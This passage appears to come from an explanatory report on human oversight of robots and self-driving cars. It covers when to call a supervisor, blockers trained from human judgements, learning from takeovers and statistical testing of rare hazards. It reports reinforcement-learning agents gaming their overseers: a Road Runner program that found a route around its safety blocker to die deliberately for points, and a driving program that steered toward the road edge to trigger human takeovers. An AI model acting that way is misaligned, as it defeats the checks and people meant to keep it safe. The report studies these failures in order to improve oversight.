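In their experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1. Their preferred ranking puts stuck robots first, then those with the highest novelty, then those most likely to get stuck. At the start of training, however, it leaves stuck robots waiting so that people can teach the others. With 100 simulated robots and 10 simulated supervisors, this ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives, which included choosing robots at random.

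In a test with four real robot arms pushing blocks and two people helping over the internet, the ranking still came first, but by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that novelty works less well with real people, who may push a block in any of several equally good ways. Copies of the program trained on such examples then disagree even though none is wrong.

Return on human effort measures productivity, but it is a poor measure of safety. Li and colleagues use a version that divides the share of successful runs by one plus the share in which a person steps in. A robot that succeeds in 60% of runs and never calls a person scores 0.6, while one that calls in every run and always succeeds scores 0.5. The first may well be the better choice for sorting parcels, but not for carrying passengers.

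### Scoring the urgency of a driving plan

*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied ranking to cars. Each car sends a message with the nearby lane lines, the objects it has detected, their predicted movements and its planned path. The message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with about 25 megabytes for the camera images. A language model on a central server writes a short explanation for the operator and scores the urgency of intervening from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means immediate danger.

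Peng and colleagues needed bad plans to train and test the model, but recordings of human driving contain few. They sorted the recorded trajectories into 15 types, such as going straight while accelerating or turning while slowing down, then replaced the plan in a scene with one of a different type. For example, if the human driver had kept a steady speed behind another car, the new plan might accelerate into it. Another AI model drafted the explanations and urgency scores, and people checked and corrected them.

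FleetAgent had 19.9% fewer "intervention failures" than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that read the same information as text. An intervention failure means that the predicted urgency was lower than the human-checked score, or more than two points higher. FleetAgent failed on 12.12% of the 1,982 test samples (about 240), compared with 15.14% (about 300) for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its failure rate was also 11% lower than GPT-4o's, which was 13.63%. The test used only recorded scenes, and no operator intervened. Unlike the general models, FleetAgent had also trained on this kind of data, and Peng and colleagues do not present the comparison as a controlled one.

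These rates are hard to interpret because most of the samples are safe. Of the 1,982 samples, 1,693 show plans that people drove and 289 (14.6%) contain a substituted plan. Suppose every human plan has a correct score of 0, 1 or 2 and every substituted plan has a higher one. A program that ignored the scene and always answered 2 would then fail on 14.6% of the samples, slightly fewer than the baseline. The real scores surely don't separate this neatly, since some substituted plans are harmless. But the failure rate alone gives little idea of how many dangerous plans FleetAgent would catch. It also counts a score of 9 for a plan that deserves a 10 as the same failure as a score of 0.

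Speed is also a limit. The model took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, which would use up most of a five-second warning before the operator could start reading. FleetAgent is better suited to deciding which of several waiting cars to help first.

### Where to set the threshold

Once a gate produces a score, somebody has to decide how high it must be to trigger a call. If the score is a true probability *p* that the moment is hazardous, the answer follows from the costs of the two errors. Staying silent risks a miss, with an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Calling risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. The gate should call when the first is larger, which means when *p* exceeds

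$$p^{*} = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

Suppose a needless call costs $1 of a supervisor's time and a missed hazard costs $10,000 on average, counting the many that end harmlessly. The system should then call when the probability of a hazard exceeds about 1 in 10,000. If supervisors can prevent the harm in only 70% of the real hazards they are called about, that threshold rises to about 1 in 7,000.

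In the opening example, 100 of a million moments were hazardous, which is also 1 in 10,000. With these costs, the gate should call a human for any moment even slightly more dangerous than average, and no operator has enough staff for that. The threshold therefore has to account for the other calls a supervisor cannot take while handling one. A call displaces almost no others when staff are idle and many during a surge, so the threshold should rise with the workload. If the operator raises it until the calls just fit the available staff, the result is the same as ThriftyDAgger's budget.

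The formula also omits the threshold's effect on supervisors, who miss more hazards when hazards are rare among their calls. A sensitive gate might flag 99 of the 100 hazards in about 9,900 calls, while a stricter one flags 80 in 800 calls. Hazards would then make up 1% of the calls from the first gate and 10% from the second. In the dashcam experiments, people missed 57% of hazards at the lower prevalence and 37% at the higher. At those rates, supervisors would recognise about 43 hazards with the sensitive gate and 50 with the stricter one, which makes about a twelfth as many calls. Control-room staff may not miss as many hazards as the dashcam participants did, so an operator would have to measure how its own staff respond at each threshold.

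Most gates do not produce true probabilities. ThriftyDAgger's risk score depends on the distance to the goal, and FleetAgent's urgency score is a rating. To convert such scores into probabilities, engineers need records of how often moments with a given score turned out badly, and few such records exist for rare hazards.

### When the model is wrong and shows no doubt

The main objection to gates based on a model's own signals is that they fail when the model is confidently wrong. Copies of a program that learned from the same examples can make the same mistake. If none of the examples showed a truck lying on its side, all the copies may treat it as open sky and agree to drive on. A learned risk score can fail in the same way, because it also learns from past runs.

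Cai and colleagues give two examples from MetaDrive. When a car in front suddenly turned right, the human expert judged that the program needed help, but the disagreement among its copies stayed below the threshold for a call. On a later curve, the copies disagreed enough to trigger a call, although the program was driving correctly. These examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how common it is.

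One remedy is a monitor that does not depend on the model it checks. Suppose the car's own gate and a separate monitor each miss 10% of hazards. Only 1% of hazards escape both if their misses are unrelated, but 10% escape if they miss the same hazards, and the monitor then adds only false alarms. Li and colleagues' progress model is partly independent because it was trained separately from the robot's control model, but a dirty camera lens could mislead both. FleetAgent's messages come from the car's own perception, so if the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the message also omits the pedestrian and the plan may look safe.

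In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) try to make the safety system independent of the main driving system from the start. A complex main system drives, while a simpler safety channel checks for critical errors and can take over to stop the car or steer it to the roadside. They want the safety channel to use methods that engineers can analyse and to avoid causes of failure that would disable both channels at once. They think duplicating the main system would not be enough, partly because it is unclear which copy to trust when the two disagree. If a person is available, the system could call them when such a disagreement occurs.

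Physical limits are another remedy. The safety channel of Törngren and colleagues extends an older design in which a high-performance controller operates freely within set bounds, and a simpler, trusted controller takes over at their edge, while recovery is still possible. The reachability rule for merges works similarly. It does not depend on the car's predictions, but it raises many false alarms in dense traffic.

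Such bounds still depend on perception, because the reachability rule cannot account for a highway car that the sensors have missed. An engineer could assume that every stretch of road the sensors cannot see contains a fast car, but then the gate would call a human even more often.

An operator can also have people check some moments at random, whatever the gate's score, but this is almost useless for catching single misses. In the opening example, the gate leaves 989,902 moments unflagged, only one of which is hazardous. Reviewers would need about 82 hours to check a random 1% of these at half a minute each, and the sample would have a 1% chance of including the hazard.

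People can check the gate that decides when to call a human by reviewing a sample of the moments it didn't flag. These reviews are much better at revealing a whole type of situation that the gate overlooks than at revealing isolated misses. If one unflagged moment in a thousand were hazardous, a sample of ten thousand would contain about ten hazards, and reviewers who recognised only half of them would still discover the problem. Reviewers can also work from recordings, in which a hard brake or a near miss a few seconds later shows what the gate should have flagged.

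## Can a system learn from the few moments at which a person steps in?

Every intervention leaves a record of the situation, what the system was about to do, and what the person did instead. If a system could learn enough from these records, people would need to step in less often and might eventually stop watching. But a system that rarely needs help produces few such records.

### Four and a half hours of blocking

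In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on three Atari games. They wanted a program to learn each game by reinforcement learning without ever making certain mistakes, even at the start. Ordinary trial and error cannot achieve this, because the program learns that a mistake is bad only after making it or a similar one.

In each game, one outcome counted as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was the paddle going near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the player shooting its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, it was the bird dying on the first level. The Pong catastrophe is artificial, since the bottom of the screen is harmless in the normal game.

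In the first stage of the experiment, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game for four and a half hours. The researcher could block any action before it took effect, and a safe action then replaced it and the program received a penalty. Next, the team paused the game and trained a *blocker*, an image classifier that imitates the researcher's decisions. They set its threshold low, hoping it would stop every catastrophic action, although it would also stop some harmless ones. Finally, the researcher left, and the blocker supervised the game at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

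Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a person and then a blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to other programs, including one they had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A developer could therefore reuse a good blocker for new versions of a system without repeating the human labour.

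The first Road Runner blocker was much less reliable. It kept deaths low for most of the training, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level without oversight. Dying at the right moment lets a player repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the program found another way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker's training data probably included few examples like this.

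Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker and spent 20 minutes correcting the person's wrong labels. After retraining, the death rate fell to a twentieth of its earlier level, so human mistakes had evidently caused much of the problem. The program's discovery also shows the risk of testing a blocker only on early behaviour, because a program that earns points by getting past it will tend to find the blocker's weaknesses.

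### Why penalties were not enough

To test whether a large penalty could teach programs to avoid catastrophes without the blocker, the researchers gave some programs the penalty but stopped blocking their actions once the human phase ended. In Pong, the penalty for a catastrophe was 46 points larger than the most a program could earn in a game, so a program could never gain by causing one. These programs caused far fewer catastrophes than programs without oversight, but in all three games the rate levelled off above zero.

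To find out why, Saunders and colleagues measured how often a trained Pong program attempted a catastrophe while a blocker was there to stop it. They varied whether the program was still learning and whether it chose its actions partly at random.

| How the program chose actions | Attempts per game while still learning | Attempts per game with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
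| Always the action it rated best | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the program was still learning, but switching off learning did. The researchers attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network forgets what it learned earlier as it adjusts to new experience. Once the program avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience no longer includes examples of what happens there, so it gradually forgets the danger until it makes the mistake again. Even after it had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to three in ten.

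A developer could prevent this by ending all learning, but the program would then stop improving. The blocker avoids the problem because it is a separate network that does not change while the program learns, which is why it has to stay on permanently.

### What the labour would cost

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed to train a blocker with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

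Here *t* is the time a person takes to judge one moment, *N* is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples, and *ρ* is the number of moments the person must watch for each catastrophe, which is one divided by the prevalence. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per moment, there was one attempted catastrophe in every 166 moments, and 120 examples were enough. The total is 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

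This took little human time because the program had only begun to learn and kept making the same mistake. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and *ρ* had risen to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with a program that was already this careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous work. At 40 hours a week, training a classifier to recognize the bottom of the screen would have taken more than a year. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a program might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, they estimated at least a year of continuous watching.

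The time the person must spend therefore rises in proportion to the rarity of catastrophes, so a safer system takes longer to learn from. The formula also assumes that the person judges every moment correctly. The dashcam participants missed slightly more than half of the hazards when hazards were rarest. A person who missed half of the catastrophes would need twice as long to collect 120 examples. The 120 they missed would happen, and would also enter the training data as examples of safe behaviour.

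A gate that calls the person only at suspicious moments would reduce the human time needed. In the opening example, where one moment in 10,000 is hazardous, the formula gives 267 hours for 120 examples. If the person sees only what a good gate flags, about one in 102 of those moments is hazardous and the total falls to 2.7 hours. The system still has to run for more than a million moments to produce the hazards, and nobody labels the hazards that the gate misses. Saunders and colleagues point out that such a gate can prevent every catastrophe only if it never misses a new kind of danger.

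Another proposal is to use a program that seeks out catastrophes early in training, so that the person sees many in a short time. This would be reasonable in a game or a simulator, but on a road, a car would deliberately attempt dangerous manoeuvres and rely on someone to stop each one.

### Harm that can still be prevented at the last moment

The experiment included only catastrophes that are *locally avoidable*, meaning that someone can still prevent them by acting just before they happen. For example, a Pong paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can move up. But when the paddle is about to lose a point, it may be unable to reach the ball because of a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier. The overseer would have to be good at Pong to prevent lost points, but only had to see a locally avoidable catastrophe coming and choose a safe alternative.

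Driving includes both recoverable and unrecoverable situations. A car drifting towards a kerb needs only a small turn of the wheel, but a car that has entered an icy bend too fast may crash whatever anyone does. A bad merge can change from recoverable to unrecoverable. The car can usually brake five seconds before the merge point, but one second before it, with a truck alongside and the ramp running out, there may be no safe action left.

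Blocking works only if the person can recognise the danger while a safe action still exists. The researchers slowed the games down to give the person more time, but nobody can do that with traffic. A person also tends to block at the last moment, so a blocker that imitates them may learn to recognise danger only when it is imminent.

### What a takeover teaches

When a person takes over a self-driving car, they block its action and demonstrate a better one. Researchers have tested several ways of learning from these demonstrations in the MetaDrive simulator. In one of the simplest, proxy value propagation, the program receives no points for reaching its destination and no penalties for crashing. It learns entirely from when a person takes over and what they do.

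Suppose the program is about to continue straight on and the person brakes instead. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, a method first presented in 2023, give braking in that situation a value of +1 and continuing a value of −1. (The AIM gate of Cai and colleagues uses the same labels with the signs reversed.) For all the other driving, the value *Q* of an action *a* in state *s* depends on the state *s′* to which it leads:

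$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The discount γ works as it does in ThriftyDAgger's risk score. If γ is 0.99 and the best action at the takeover is worth 1, the action ten steps earlier is worth about 0.90. The program learns to choose the action with the highest value, so what it learns from a few takeovers also affects what it does in the moments before them.

When the person does not intervene, the method treats the program's driving as acceptable. This driving gets no labels, but it shows which states follow from which actions, so that values can spread between states. When Peng and colleagues discarded this data, success in the CARLA simulator fell from 73% to 33%. When they kept the data but stopped values from spreading, success in the MetaDrive simulator fell from 86% to 22%.

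The absence of a takeover is good evidence of safe driving only if the person is paying attention. Peng and colleagues assume that the person is attentive throughout training. This is reasonable while the car still drives badly and something happens every few seconds, but much less so once it drives well for hours, because a supervisor may overlook a rare hazard. In the second or two before a takeover, the person may also have already disapproved but not yet reacted.

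### How a program can exploit its supervisor

If situations in which a person takes over have high values, the program may learn to cause them. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, found this while developing an earlier method, HACO. In one version, the program learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road so that the person would take control. Without a person, it completed none of the test routes.

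HACO prevents this by charging the program a cost at the first step of each takeover, and spreading that cost back to earlier actions too. The cost depends on how much the program's action differed from the person's:

$$\text{cost} = 1 - \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two actions when each is drawn as an arrow with steering on one axis and acceleration on the other. The cost is zero if the arrows point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. A fixed cost for every takeover did not work, because people react late. By the time they grab the wheel, the program may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed cost then punishes the correction. A car trained this way learned to stay at the starting point.

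The complete method worked well. In about 50 minutes, a person supervised 30,000 steps of driving and was in control for 8,316 of them. The car had about 30 collisions during training and afterwards completed 83% of test routes by itself. The table compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning and two later methods.

| Method | Steps of training | Steps with a person in control | Collisions during training | Test routes completed |
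|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 | 0 | about 2,770 | 82% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 8,316 | 30 | 83% |
| Proxy value propagation | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 86% |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 83% |

The three human-supervised methods clearly improve on ordinary reinforcement learning, with roughly a hundredth of the collisions in the best cases. The table does not show which of the three is best, because the results depend heavily on who is supervising and how. When Peng and colleagues had a person supervise HACO with a keyboard, instead of the steering wheel used in the original study, it completed only 14% of test routes. Many of these comparisons also rely on a single training run with one person.

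H-DSAC, the newest method in the table, comes from *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It gives the same +1 and −1 labels but estimates a range of possible values for each action rather than a single number. The researchers also used it to train a real vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. Training took 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, or a little under three hours, though they describe it as about two. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete its training route without help, and it later drove a second route. They report no failure rate for these drives, so the experiment shows that such training is possible on real roads but gives little idea of how safe the trained vehicle is.

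### Correcting mistakes before the takeover

A program that copies its supervisor's takeovers may also copy their lateness. Several newer methods try to move the lesson to an earlier moment.

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the supervisor sees a line of dots on the screen showing where the car is heading over the next second. If the dots run into an obstacle, the supervisor can take over before the car is in danger. The program then applies the correction to the present state and to the next four states the car would have reached, assuming the person would have preferred the same action in each. The method works best with about four predicted states. With fewer, the program learns too little about the danger ahead, and with many more, the correction no longer suits the situation.

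The car trained in MetaDrive for 12 minutes with a real person, who was in control for 2,900 of 10,000 steps. It then completed 76% of test routes, compared with 45% for ThriftyDAgger and 46% for proxy value propagation with the same number of steps. A human driver completed 95%. Part of the improvement may come from the display, which makes the supervisor's job easier.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, used a driving model that states in words what it will do before it acts. For the second before each takeover, they replaced its words with a warning such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". Nobody had demonstrated the right steering or braking for that second, but the model had already learned to match its driving to its words. It then practised in reconstructions of the takeover scenes. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult simulated routes, its driving score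 rose from 84.8 to 89.7 out of 100. The average time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit something if nothing changed, increased by 12%.

The "expert" that took over was a rule-based program with perfect information about the simulated traffic. It intervened whenever it predicted a collision within one second. The experiment therefore used no human time, but its data also lacked the late and unnecessary takeovers that make human data hard to use.

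For *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 driver takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers often intervened because the car was following the wrong route or changing lanes badly, and only 22% of the raw records concerned obstacles. Some drivers took over too late, and others took over when the car's plan was reasonable.

Copying the recordings would therefore teach the car to repeat some of its mistakes. A recording that begins three seconds before a takeover contains three seconds of the car's mistake, followed by the driver's correction. Ren and colleagues generated alternatives by starting the driver's correction between half a second and two and a half seconds earlier, and by varying the car's plans. A separate model scored the alternatives. It had been trained to give higher scores to paths like those in normal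 driving and lower scores to any recorded path that led to a takeover within six seconds. The researchers replaced the recorded path only during those six seconds, and only if an alternative scored clearly higher, which happened about a third of the time.

The original model failed in 171 of 587 difficult test scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. A model that simply copied the recordings failed in 145, and the new model failed in 108. Copying the recordings made the car slightly worse at handling vehicles that cut in front of it, while the new method made it better. The other vehicles in the reconstructions repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the car, so the figures are only a rough guide to performance on the road. The new model still failed in nearly half of the scenes where it had to pass an obstacle despite oncoming traffic.

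### Asking about hazards before they happen

All of these methods can learn only after the system does something dangerous or nearly dangerous. The alternative is to show people imagined situations and ask which are unsafe. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presented a method for this called ReQueST. The system first learns to simulate its surroundings from recorded behaviour. It then generates imagined sequences of events, a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the system learns to predict the labels.

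The method looks for questions whose answers would be most useful. It invents four kinds of sequence: those whose labels it is least sure of, those it expects to be very good, those it expects to be very bad, and those least like anything it has already asked about. The second kind is useful because it exposes mistakes that the program might otherwise exploit, such as a dangerous shortcut that it wrongly rates as good. Each question is the sequence τ that maximises

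$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where *J* measures how well the sequence fits one of the four aims and *p* is how likely the learned simulator considers it. A small λ allows strange situations that may teach the program more, but a person may not be able to make sense of them. In a car-racing game, the most realistic sequences worked best.

In one test, a program had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting one, and never entered the trap. Programs that got feedback only on situations they had reached never learned about the trap, and failed 75% of the time. The test favoured ReQueST, since the other programs had almost no chance of finding the trap during training. The experiment also did not include human error, because a program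 with the correct answers took the place of the human.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea with real people and a more complex world. A simulated robot had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the platform, trying not to fall, so that the program could learn to simulate it. Two rounds of questions took another ten hours. Contractors watched short clips generated by this simulation and drew a curve showing how good or bad each moment was, with low values near the edge.

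Across platforms of different sizes, this approach led to between a third and a twentieth as many falls during training as ordinary reinforcement learning, which caused more than 900 even in the easiest case. The remaining falls all happened because the contractors made mistakes while exploring. The robot trained this way rarely fell, but it collected only two apples on average, while the conventionally trained one collected all three.

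When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the robot was about as safe as before. The program had learned from the positions near the edge, which the contractors had marked as bad. This would not work for dangers that give no warning. If a robot is holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, the cup is safe until the robot lets go, so there may be no "nearly dropped" state to learn from.

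### Human hours and remaining failures

The tasks differ too much for a direct ranking, but the human time and the failures that remained are as follows:

| What people did | Human time | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked actions in Pong | 4.5 hours | No catastrophes |
| Blocked actions in Road Runner | 4.5 hours, plus 20 minutes correcting labels | One death per 10,000 frames |
| Took over a simulated car (HACO) | 50 minutes | 30 collisions in training, and 17% of test routes not completed |
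| Took over production cars in normal use | No extra supervision | Failures in 18% of difficult reconstructed scenes |
| Explored a 3D platform and judged imagined clips | 170 hours | Falls by contractors, and a third of the apples not collected |

Imagined hazards required the most human time, but 160 of the 170 hours went into building the simulator. A developer could reuse it for other tasks in the same surroundings, and for driving, much of the data could come from people's ordinary trips. The human time required depends on how hard the world is to simulate rather than on how rare hazards are in operation, because the program can generate as many hazards as it needs. A busy junction is far more complicated than a platform with three apples, and if the simulator's data never included a mattress on the road, the program is unlikely to generate a question about one.

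Learning from takeovers seems to need the least human time partly because the novice driving systems in the simulator made so many mistakes. The person was in control for more than a quarter of HACO's training steps. As a car improves, somebody has to watch for longer to see each new mistake, just as with blocking. Production cars don't require this extra watching only because their drivers are supposed to be watching anyway, so manufacturers that remove the driver also lose this source of corrections.

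A car trained from takeovers could also have a blocker. None of the takeover methods leaves a separate safeguard after training, and a car that fails on one route in six still needs one. It would be best to collect examples for the blocker early, while the car still makes many mistakes and a person is already watching. In Pong, a blocker trained on a beginner's mistakes worked for every later program. In Road Runner, a more experienced program made a mistake that the beginner had not, so a developer would need to bring people back from time to time to look for new mistakes.

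## How is oversight tested when the dangerous event hardly ever happens?

Suppose a blocker meets *n* hazards in a test and stops every one. It may still have a small miss rate and have passed by luck. If it misses a share *m* of hazards, and each miss is independent of the others, its chance of missing none is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out any miss rate for which this chance is below 5%. The largest miss rate that remains possible satisfies

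$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the blocker must therefore stop about 300 hazards in a row. If one moment in 10,000 is hazardous, the test has to cover three million moments. A person who checked each of them for half a minute, to find out which were hazardous, would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 working years. If the blocker misses a single hazard, the requirement rises from 300 hazards to about 470.

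The hazards must also differ from one another. If the 300 hazards are 30 situations in ten versions each, and a blocker that stops one version always stops the other nine, the test contains only 30 independent trials. Even with a perfect score, the true miss rate could then be almost 10%.

### Driving until something goes wrong

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to whole cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the same death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion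 miles, or 500 years for the hundred cars.

Fleets have grown a great deal since then. In February 2026, Waymo reported driving four million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years. Waymo will also change its software many times in that period, and miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

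These figures assume that nobody knows anything about a car before its first mile. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) start from a belief about how often hazardous events occur and update it as the miles accumulate. In the simplest version of their model, earlier evidence counts as miles already driven. If simulations and track tests justify as much confidence as 200 million miles without a death, the car needs only 75 million more to reach the required 275 million. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million.

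The hard part is justifying the first 200 million. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, defends this kind of reasoning as more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's, because nobody builds a car without taking precautions. But it adds that strong claims remain hard to prove, because confidence in the car's safety after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

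### Planted and replayed hazards

A tester can create the hazards instead of waiting for them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, put the open-source driving system Autoware through 14 basic tests in simulation. For the test in which another car cuts in ahead, they took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic, calculated how hard the automated car would have to brake in each possible case, and chose more cases from the difficult end of the range. They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant failure.

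Autoware passed six of the 14 tests. In one test it failed, it hit a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk about 79% of the time. In another, it crashed in fewer than 3% of its left turns across oncoming traffic. The number of tests passed therefore gives little idea, alone, of how dangerous the system is.

The team also planted hazards on a test track, where low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into the path of a Tesla. The Tesla stopped in time in all ten trials, five with each dummy. For each hazard, five stops in five trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Liu and colleagues intended the track test only to show that the method works with real cars.

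Planted hazards reveal failures only in situations that somebody has thought of. A test made up of strange situations, such as a charging moose or a falling mattress, could miss most of the crashes that matter. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

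Recordings of real driving contain hazards that nobody would have invented, but finding them takes a search. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* that Waymo researchers searched 6.4 million miles of driving. The 11 kinds of rare scene that the Waymo researchers selected, such as a flock of birds crossing the road, made up 0.03% of the data. Xiong and colleagues trained a model to score recorded scenes by risk. Given one hazardous scene and one harmless one, it ranks the hazardous scene higher about 79% of the time. Using the model would shorten a search, but if hazards were as rare as in Waymo's data, most high-scoring scenes would probably still be harmless.

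Replaying old failures can also give false reassurance, because a system may learn to handle those exact situations and still fail in others. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested five simulated humanoids that had learned to stand without falling. They replayed the situations in which each humanoid had fallen during training. One no longer fell in any of them but still fell in other situations. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a way to avoid exact repeats by using records of real crashes to guide simulated drivers in new scenes, so that they create danger in the ways people do.

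### Searching for failures with a learned predictor

Uesato and colleagues also trained a network to predict which starting situations would lead to failure. The finished systems failed too rarely to provide training examples. After training on 300,000 attempts, a typical humanoid fell once in 110,000. But earlier versions had fallen often, so the network learned which situations were difficult from the developers' existing records of those versions. To look for a failure, a tester generates many starting situations, runs the one the network rates riskiest, and repeats this until the system fails.

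For a typical humanoid, the search found a fall in 33 attempts, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, where failure meant hitting a wall, it took about 5 attempts instead of 1,000. The median reduction in attempts was 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for driving. Random testing of the humanoid would have taken about 77 hours to find one fall, while the search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

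These savings depend on earlier versions failing in ways similar to the final one. A tester relying on a predictor trained on early versions of the Road Runner program would have had little reason to check the corner where the experienced version waited for the coyote.

Finding a failure does not show how common it is either. A search would eventually find a crash both for a car that crashes once in a thousand merges and for one that crashes once in a billion, but only the second might be safe enough to use.

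### Making failures common, then correcting the count

*Importance sampling* is a way to estimate a failure rate from a test with an artificially large share of dangerous situations. The tester gives each failure a weight, which is the probability of that situation in real operation divided by its probability in the test. If *Cᵢ* is 1 when trial *i* fails and 0 when it doesn't, and *Wᵢ* is the weight, the estimated failure rate over *n* trials is

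$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,C_i$$

Suppose 1% of a car's merges take place in dense traffic in the rain, and it fails in 1 in 100 of these and 1 in 100,000 of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 1.1 in 10,000, so a random test of 10,000 merges would produce about one failure, which is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

The tester instead makes half of the 10,000 merges wet and dense, which is 50 times their share on the road. Each failure in these merges therefore has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each failure in an ordinary merge has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The test should produce about 50 failures in the wet, dense merges and probably none in the others. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is close to the true rate.

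In about one run in twenty, however, the test also includes a failure in an ordinary merge, which has as much weight as 99 failures in the rain and raises the estimate to about 3 in 10,000. The estimates are correct on average, but a tester who runs the test only once will usually get one that is slightly too low and occasionally one that is far too high. Because of this variation, the test is only about five times as efficient as random testing, although it produces 45 times as many failures.

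Uesato and colleagues show that the best test makes each situation more common in proportion to the square root of its failure probability. In the example, the test would do slightly better if about a quarter of its merges were wet and dense, instead of half.

Uesato and colleagues used their learned predictor in place of known failure rates and estimated the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time. This took 750 trials instead of 11,000 in the driving simulator, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover every way of failing. As a precaution, they suggest running a random test alongside, which at most doubles the number of trials. If the random test finds several failures, the tester can use its result instead.

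### Training the traffic to be dangerous

Real traffic is much harder to reweight than two kinds of merge. In a simulation, every nearby car may choose a manoeuvre ten times a second. The weight for a whole scene is the product of a ratio for each choice:

$$W = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here *P* is the probability that ordinary drivers would choose the manoeuvres *u* in situation *s*, and *q* is the probability that the test's drivers would. After 100 steps, the product is about 0.00003 if every ratio is 0.9 and nearly 14,000 if every ratio is 1.1, so a few scenes can dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, say that problems like this have confined many testing methods to short scenes with few moving objects.

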